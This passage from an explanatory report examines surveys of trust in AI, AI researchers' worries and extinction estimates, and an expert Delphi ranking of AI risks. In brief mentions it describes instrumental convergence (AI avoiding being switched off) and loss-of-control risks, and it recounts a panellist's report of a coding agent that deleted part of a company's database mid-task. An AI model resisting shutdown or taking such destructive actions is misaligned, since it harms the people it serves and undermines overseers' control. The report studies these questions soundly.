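Part of the difference may come from experience. Among people with experience of the kind of AI in question, 82% in emerging economies had seen or felt benefits, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills more serious gaps in poorer countries. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions is presumably more useful to someone who lives far from a doctor.

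Training may also help explain why trust is higher in emerging economies, where half of respondents reported some AI education, compared with about a third in advanced economies. But AI literacy was only weakly associated with trust in a statistical model of all the answers. A rise of one standard deviation in literacy was associated with a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in trust, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.62 for confidence in laws and institutions.

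The last figure is probably inflated, so it is weaker evidence that regulation creates trust than it appears. One of the questions behind it was whether there were enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is close to asking whether they trust it. Also, 83% of respondents did not know of any law or government policy on AI in their own country, so their confidence may reflect what they think of their government in general. Finally, the survey took all its measurements at one time, so the model cannot show whether confidence in institutions produces trust in AI or the other way round.

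### Measurement invariance

These explanations assume that the difference between countries is real. Researchers can compare average scores only if the scale works the same way in every country, a condition called measurement invariance.

Suppose ten people in country A and ten in country B have exactly the same attitudes to AI. In country A, four of them answer 5 on the 1 to 7 scale, three answer 4 and three answer 3. The average is 4.1, and the 40% who answered above 4 count as willing to trust AI. In country B, people consider it polite to answer more positively, so everyone marks one point higher. The average there is 5.1, and 70% count as willing.

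That hypothetical gap of 30 percentage points is larger than the 18-point gap between emerging and advanced economies in the Melbourne survey. The published country scores average about 4.5 for emerging economies and 3.8 for advanced ones, so a shift of less than one point could account for the entire difference. The gap between Nigeria (5.3) and Finland (3.2) is much harder to explain this way.

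Statisticians usually test for invariance in three steps. They first check that the questions group together as one attitude in every country, and then that a given increase in trust raises the answers by the same amount everywhere. If both hold, researchers can compare how trust relates to other things, such as income, across countries. To compare average trust, they must also check that people with equal trust give equal answers to each question, whatever their country.

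Gillespie and colleagues had professionals translate the questions and translate them back, and they checked that answers to related questions were consistent. These are sensible precautions, but their account of the methods includes no test of invariance. Pew's single questions do not allow such a test, which needs several questions about the same attitude. Even a successful test would not prove that a difference in scores is a difference in trust, because if everyone in country B added a point to every answer, the data would look the same as if people there were more trusting.

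The Melbourne data are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that people in emerging economies just choose higher numbers. If they did, they should also have reported more worry, but 56% of them felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 64% in advanced economies. Many more felt optimistic (82% compared with 61%). A habit of speaking well of new technology could still produce both results. One way to check is to describe a fictional person, such as somebody who uses a chatbot for recipes but never for medical advice, and ask respondents how much that person trusts AI. If people in one country consistently rate the person as more trusting, researchers can correct for the difference.

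### The output, the company and the regulator

Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is safer, because their answering habits should largely cancel out. In the Melbourne survey, 65% of people believed that AI systems produce accurate and useful output, but 52% believed that the systems are safe and ethically sound. The researchers also randomly assigned each respondent to answer about AI in general, generative AI (such as chatbots), AI in healthcare, or AI in hiring and promotion. Willingness to trust was 52% for healthcare and between 42% and 45% for the other three.

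Trusting an AI company differs from trusting its products, since someone could believe a chatbot's answers and still doubt that its maker will protect their data. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling firm Morning Consult, measures trust in companies by asking whether people trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". Gillespie and colleagues asked about confidence in organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. In emerging economies, 84% of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64% in advanced economies. For national governments, the gap was much smaller (65% and 58%).

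Poushter and colleagues asked how far people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries surveyed, the median share expressing trust was 55% for their own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. In the table below, the first column of figures gives the Melbourne survey's average score for trust in AI, and the others give Pew's percentages for trust in regulators.

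| Country | Trust in AI (1 to 7) | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.5 | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| Greece | 4.1 | 22% | 37% | 34% |
| India | 5.2 | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Japan | 3.5 | 41% | 41% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 46% | 79% | 79% |

Germans were among the least trusting of AI but had a lot of faith in their country to regulate it, while the reverse was true of Greeks. Nigerians trusted AI more than anyone, yet fewer than half trusted Nigeria to regulate it. Rankings of these countries by "trust in AI" could therefore be quite different depending on whether they measure trust in the technology or in national regulation.

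Trust in regulators also seems to depend heavily on politics. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but many of them must have heard nothing about AI and so can hardly have been judging Indian AI policy.

The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) describes Pew's next, broader round of surveys, which covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In several of these countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, people trusted China more than the US or the EU to regulate AI responsibly.

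The choice of question can also make the results look more optimistic or pessimistic. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found pessimism about jobs and inequality in that Pew round. Five days later, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reported that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West. The two findings are compatible, since a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still be hopeful about it overall.

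Trends over time also depend on the survey. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team's programme had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and people became less convinced that its benefits outweigh its risks. But between 2022 and 2025, according to Ipsos data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share who thought the benefits outweigh the drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China, while the Melbourne averages fell in all three countries.

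The results may differ partly because the surveys asked about different things. The Melbourne comparison over time covered AI in general, AI in healthcare and AI in hiring, but left out generative AI because the 2022 survey had not asked about it. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI. People may have grown more positive about chatbots while becoming more suspicious of software that screens job applicants. The Ipsos data also extend one year further.

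### Using AI without trusting it

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least 20% used AI without being willing to trust it, even if everyone who was willing to trust it also used it. The same calculation gives at least 19% in advanced economies and at least 23% in emerging ones.

Many of these people were neutral rather than distrustful. Only 35% of respondents were unwilling to trust AI, and 34% rarely or never used it. These two groups probably overlap only partly, because the correlation between trust and use was only 0.48. The random assignment also makes trust and use harder to compare, since somebody who used ChatGPT every day might have answered the trust questions about hiring software.

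People can have good reasons to use AI without trusting it much. They can ask a chatbot for a draft and correct it, or use it for tasks where a mistake would do no harm. Some may feel they have no choice, as half of employees said they would be left behind if they did not use AI. Among employees who never used AI at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason, while 58% said AI was not useful or necessary for their job.

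Chatbot use can grow even when more people expect AI to harm society than to help it. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one.

People can use a chatbot without relying on it, but two thirds of employees in the Melbourne survey said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. This suggests that people who are wary of AI do not always act cautiously. Americans averaged 3.8 on the Melbourne trust scale, slightly closer to unwilling than willing to trust AI, yet US participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues usually adopted the model's answer on multiple-choice questions. The contrast is only suggestive, because the study involved different people and its questions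 had little at stake.

None of the surveys can show whether trust is too high or too low, because that depends on how often the AI is right about what each person asks it. To find out, researchers would first have to ask people how much they trust and use a particular tool for a particular task. They could then ask what people did the last time they used the tool, including whether they checked the answer, and how a mistake would have affected them.

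Better still, a survey could include a short reliance experiment in which an AI's advice was sometimes wrong. Each person would need to see only one or two pieces of bad advice, because researchers would be estimating a rate for the country, not for each person. With a random sample of 1,000 people, one such question would estimate the share who follow bad advice to within about three percentage points. The questions would have to be equally difficult in every country, which is a separate problem, but the results would not depend on how people interpret "somewhat willing".

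## Surveys of what AI researchers worry about

When one survey asked AI researchers what most worries them about AI, about 3% named existential risk. In another, at least half of the researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more. The surveys asked different questions, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

### The University College London survey

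The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China.

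One open-ended question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies into 51 categories, some of which appear below.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
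| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Uncritical use (blind trust) | 3.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

No single worry dominated the answers. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which concern what people do with AI after its release. Blind trust, which reliance experiments study, came up almost as often as existential risk.

Respondents' worries also varied with what they expected of AI. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. This is to be expected, because people who doubt that AI will become that capable have little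 reason to fear it and good reason to object to the hype.

### How firm the 3% is

The team could assign up to three categories to one answer, so the percentages add up to about 137%. The 3.4% for existential risk, or roughly 126 people, may therefore include some who also mentioned something else.

But the team also counted closely related worries separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12.0%, which is an upper limit because some answers probably fell into more than one of the five categories. It is also a generous limit, since a person can worry about alignment without expecting a catastrophe. The team's example for alignment is about making important decisions with AI systems that may not share our interests.

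A different coding scheme could therefore have more than tripled the headline figure, to 12%. Existential risk would still not have been the main worry, because about twice that share mentioned some kind of misuse.

The misuse categories are also rather loose. Karanam explains in a blog post about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that she was the main coder, that the categories depended on subjective judgement, and that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. One answer filed under incorrect or inappropriate use called AI a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds at least as much like malicious use. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to wipe out humanity with a virus could also have ended up under malicious use. The paper reports no check of whether a second coder would have sorted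 the answers the same way.

The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses analysed represent only 4.3% of those invited. A low response rate can distort the results if people with a particular worry are less likely to answer. If researchers who worried most about existential risk were half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, which is still small. The survey was also only in English and went to people who had published in English, so it may poorly represent researchers in China and some other countries.

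### Researchers and the British public

The UCL team compared its results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

The two groups agreed more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both had the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. After that, the public chose worse customer service and researchers chose reduced social interaction. The study compared researchers worldwide with the public in one country, but the team found no substantial differences when it looked at UK-based researchers separately.

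Somebody who expects enormous benefits and enormous harms from AI may answer the question about balance in the same way as somebody who expects little of either. To distinguish these views, *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (Bao, Calice and Brossard, 2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9% of the scientists belonged to a group that saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 9.5% of the scientists were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public. The scientists who saw both high risks and high benefits outnumbered those who were simply positive (20.6%) by about two to one, so scientists' enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence that they think it is safe.

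### Asking for the probability of extinction

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All respondents estimated the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 5%. Each respondent also answered one of three further questions, assigned at random, about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

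| Cause and period | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 51% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer to the first question was 16.2%. The average is far above the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

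The third question should have produced lower answers than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Its more vivid description may have made the outcome seem more likely. However, different people answered each question, and a gap between 47% and 51% could be due to chance.

The doubling of the median, the figure reported in headlines, overstates how much the answers changed. People tend to give round numbers, so if 47% of them answer 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, the next popular answer down. If that share rises to just 51%, the median becomes 10%.

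### How both answers can be honest

Respondents to the UCL question had to choose one worry from everything that might go wrong with AI, while respondents to the probability question estimated how likely one specified outcome was, whether or not they would have thought of it themselves.

If 100 researchers all believed that AI has a 5% chance of eventually causing human extinction and is almost certain to flood the internet with false information, all 100 might name misinformation as their biggest worry. A survey on biggest worries would then accurately show that nobody worries most about existential risk, and a survey on the probability of extinction would accurately show a median estimate of 5%.

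The survey by Grace and colleagues provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers who gave those probabilities of extinction also rated how much concern eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. They too put the spread of false information first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

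Most researchers evidently don't rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. If they did, they would put extinction near the top, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

Respondents may care more about problems that are close at hand. Those in the 2023 survey read a description of the worry that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may also have had a milder outcome than extinction in mind, since the question about extinction also included disempowerment.

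The 5% could also be a rough guess that people give only because they are asked for a number. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the same form. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to working with numbers, but 5% is still not a precise measurement of what they believe.

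### The argument over prediction questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such numbers. They argue that the 2023 survey treated respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that expertise in building AI does not make anyone good at predicting its effects on society. They also argue that a probability hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and excludes the views of people who would describe the risks differently.

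Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey for a similar reason. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes included that assumption, but the three questions in the table did not, and their medians were the same or higher.

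Katja Grace, who leads the survey at the research organisation AI Impacts, replied to its critics in October 2025. AI Impacts' *FAQ* accepts that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed it up is already relying on a guess about its harms and benefits, usually without stating it. The survey answers also refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction, which some people had offered as a reason for the public to relax.

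This is a good defence of asking the question, but a weaker defence of relying on the number. The survey shows that many researchers are unwilling to dismiss the possibility of extinction. It is much weaker evidence of whether the real risk is 0.5%, 5% or 20%, and forecasters with strong track records tend to give much lower figures than AI researchers do.

The reply is more convincing on the suspicion that worried people were more eager to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Participants were paid, which should have attracted some people with no strong views. Most importantly, the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

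A survey without these precautions can produce very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a nearly identical question to people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was around 50%. The difference may be partly because these people had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, although the paper notes that changes to the wording, the answer format and the date may also have contributed.

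AI Impacts also criticises the UCL survey for its response rate, which it puts at 4%, against 15% for its own. But the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% includes only the responses that UCL analysed. If everyone who started the UCL survey is counted, its rate is 7.6%. If only people who finished are counted, the rates are 5.3% for UCL and about 14% for AI Impacts. On either measure, AI Impacts' response rate was still roughly double UCL's or more, partly because it paid participants and UCL did not.

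Neither team is neutral. O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks", and they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. The questions each team chose therefore deserve close scrutiny, though the answers are still worth considering.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

Researchers might disagree about existential risk because some have never come across the arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested this with 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning. Participants rated how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how much they agreed with statements about risk.

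Many respondents did not know AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

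Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of everyone else. But only about 25 people were familiar with the term, so the 15% is roughly four people.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read about safety. About 9% of the sample were professional safety researchers, most of them from the same fellowship programme as Field. They knew the terms from their work, which they had probably chosen because they were already concerned.

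The survey also included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants then rated the same statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that scepticism would fade if researchers heard the arguments, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text.

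Field proposes that a deeper source of disagreement is whether experts think of AI as a tool that people can control or as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Each view goes with a set of opinions about how dangerous AI is and how soon anyone should build AGI. That could explain why a short text changes so few minds, but it doesn't explain why people hold one view and not the other.

The survey is another example of how much wording matters. In it, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it. But a journalist who cited only one of these figures could make researchers look dismissive or alarmed.

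### Opinion since 2024

The UCL answers date from the summer of 2024. By September 2026, that year's AI incidents and new warnings from researchers had pushed the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, as Martin describes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Answers to an open question depend on what people have in mind at the time, so loss of control would probably come up more often today.

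Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. But the surveys used different questions, so the gap between their results is not a reliable measure of how far opinion has moved.

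A repeat of the same questions would be better evidence. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. A year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. It put the extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' had. The paper cautions that the models were probably echoing their training data, including published surveys of experts, so their answers can't show what researchers think now.

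## A structured ranking of AI risks by 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts compared 24 risks from AI for the five years to September 2030. The experts could revise their ratings after reading the group's answers and reasons, whereas the surveys of AI researchers questioned each person once, without showing them anyone else's answers.

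Researchers use the Delphi method to get some of the benefits of a group discussion with less social pressure. In a meeting, junior people may defer to a famous professor, and most people dislike being the only one to disagree. Anonymous written answers weaken both pressures. Reading other people's reasons can also clear up disagreements that arise only because two people understood a question differently. But participants can see where the middle of the group is and may drift towards it, so agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

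### Who took part

The team directly invited 826 people, some from its own database of experts and others nominated by participants. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

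These rules probably favoured people who were already worried about AI, because somebody who thinks its dangers are overblown is less likely to have spent two years working on them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more concerned than others. Their figures describe opinion among specialists in AI risk, a much narrower group than the AI-paper authors whom the University College London team sampled at random.

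Of the 211 panellists whose region is recorded, 79% were from Europe or North America. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Nine panellists worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but according to the paper it did not influence the data or the analysis.

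### Three rounds of answers

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from earlier lists of AI risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October, they saw charts of the group's ratings, the anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments written by a language model, and could then change their answers. They did the same in November with the October results. The survey form was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If experts who felt they disagreed with the group were more likely to drop out, the final answers would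 overstate agreement.

After reading other people's comments, one expert changed their rating of schools from minimally to highly vulnerable to problems caused by interacting AI systems. Another disputed a statement in one of the summaries that AI has no real goals of its own. The expert described a coding agent that had reportedly deleted part of a company's database while carrying out a task, and argued that this conflicted with human goals whatever one calls the agent's motive.

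The American Foundation for the Blind's *Appendix A* describes another Delphi study that also had three rounds but began with interviews to find out which themes mattered. Saeri and colleagues started from a fixed list, which makes the risks easier to compare but leaves less room for risks that are not on it.

### How points become a ranking

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was. They did this first for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no further precautions specific to AI. One expert's answer might look like this:

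| Level of harm | Score | Points | Score × points ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Minor | 2 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Substantial | 3 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Severe | 4 | 35 | 1.40 |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 100 | 3.50 |

The expert's mean severity for this risk is 3.50, and their probability of a catastrophe is 20%. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by the research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, describes the same calculation. The team then averaged the experts' answers for each risk.

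An expert who put 50 points on substantial harm and 50 on severe harm would also have a mean of 3.50, but would see no chance of catastrophe. Ranking risks by mean severity can therefore produce a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe. The formula also treats the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, although the first could be a loss of a few thousand dollars and the second a million deaths.

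These were the five risks with the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
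| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the pursuit of wrong goals, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. Only 0.05 points separate the five risks, so their order means very little. If the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe, false information would not be in the top five, because AI systems pursuing their own goals scored higher, at about 17%.

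Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. These figures are averages of probabilities, although MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* describes its chart as showing the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". A few high estimates can raise an average well above what most experts believe. If eight of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other two put it at 65%, the average is 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, so the typical expert may have given lower probabilities than the published figures.

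### What precautions might change

The experts also rated each risk assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Mean severity fell for every risk, but the experts still gave five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). The figure for environmental harm is less reliable than the others because so few experts rated it. Among the five risks that ranked highest without these efforts, competitive dynamics had the largest drop in the chance of catastrophe, from about 17% to 7%.

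The description of the precautions was deliberately short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that the nuclear industry does not cut costs on safety. Another noticed that the ratings for over-reliance had shifted by about five points between the two scenarios, and wondered how much of the shift came from people preferring round numbers.

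As a group, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. That includes harm to AI systems themselves, which the team left out of its charts because the scale didn't cover it and experts struggled with the question. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that this risk amounts to nothing. The 5% minimum across such different risks may partly reflect a habit of assigning a few percentage points to every level of the scale, much as respondents in other surveys seem to settle on 5% when asked about extinction.

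### Over-reliance and the experts' top concerns

After three rounds of discussion, the experts still had no shared list of priorities. In a separate question, all 272 were asked to choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation and influence at 22.1%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

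Over-reliance ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. The survey's definition included emotional dependence on AI and treating it like a person, as well as following a wrong output. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because only people who claimed expertise in the subject (111 in this case) rated its severity, while all respondents could name it as a concern. They also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried respondents.

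The second explanation is convincing. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, discrimination and loss of privacy, but had no entry for losing skills or judgement. One expert who chose over-reliance as a top concern called it a gradual erosion of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI. Much of that damage could also come after 2030. Another expert commented that people stop being suspicious of tools that are nearly always accurate. Reliance experiments raise the same worry about better AI.

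A risk can also be very likely to do damage without being likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an expert thinks over-reliance has a 10% chance of causing minor harm, 70% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the mean is 3.15. For a second risk, the same expert assigns 15%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 25% to the five levels from negligible to catastrophic, which gives a slightly higher mean of 3.20. Yet the expert is 90% sure that over-reliance will do at least substantial harm and only 65% sure of this for the other risk, so the expert could reasonably worry more about over-reliance.

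The categories probably also lowered over-reliance's severity ranking. The headache patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice is over-relying, but the definition of false information also covers people who come to harm by acting on false beliefs. An expert who counted such cases as false information, which ranked fifth for severity, might have had little harm left to attribute to over-reliance. In another part of the survey, experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to over-reliance, so the low rank does not mean they thought it harmless.

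### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) included this definition, but someone who read only the headline would probably think of mass death before financial loss.

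Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. In its published instructions, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied, so one kind of harm was enough to make an outcome catastrophic. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year losing a year's work would count as catastrophic, even though this could happen in a future that went well overall. Others wrote that cyberattacks and scams involving AI had already passed the threshold, which they took to be $20 billion a year.

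The team had raised the threshold for catastrophic financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. Severe losses ended at $10 billion, so losses between the two figures had no category. Saeri and colleagues also admit that harms treated as equivalent may not be equally severe, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

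It was also unclear what baseline the experts should measure harm against. Vasco Grilo, commenting on a co-author's online announcement of the study (Slattery, 2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. One of the panellists had raised a similar problem, asking whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. The same question applies to fraud, because criminals who now use AI would still have stolen some of the money without it.

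These problems make it hard to say what a 10% chance of catastrophe means for policy. Saeri and colleagues write that it would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks, and MIT Sloan describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". But the frameworks cited in the paper for this are for American dams. Engineers can inspect a dam and study how others have failed, whereas the 10% is an average of opinions about many kinds of harm. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Forecasters would probably have given lower figures, too.

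### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The probabilities of the 18 risks can't simply be added together, because at 10% or more each they would total at least 180%. Treating the risks as independent looks more sensible. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15%, which leaves about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

That figure is also wrong, because the risks overlap. Suppose a company releases a model without proper tests, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to make a deadly virus. An expert could count this one event under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One panellist gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms.

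If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. With less overlap, it would be higher. The experts did not estimate this combined probability, and it cannot be calculated from the separate percentages, which came from a different set of experts for each risk.

### Numerical consensus

The panel also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus by a numerical rule. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. Suppose 20 experts rate how vulnerable AI users and schools are to scams:

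| Rating | AI users | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (extremely vulnerable) | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
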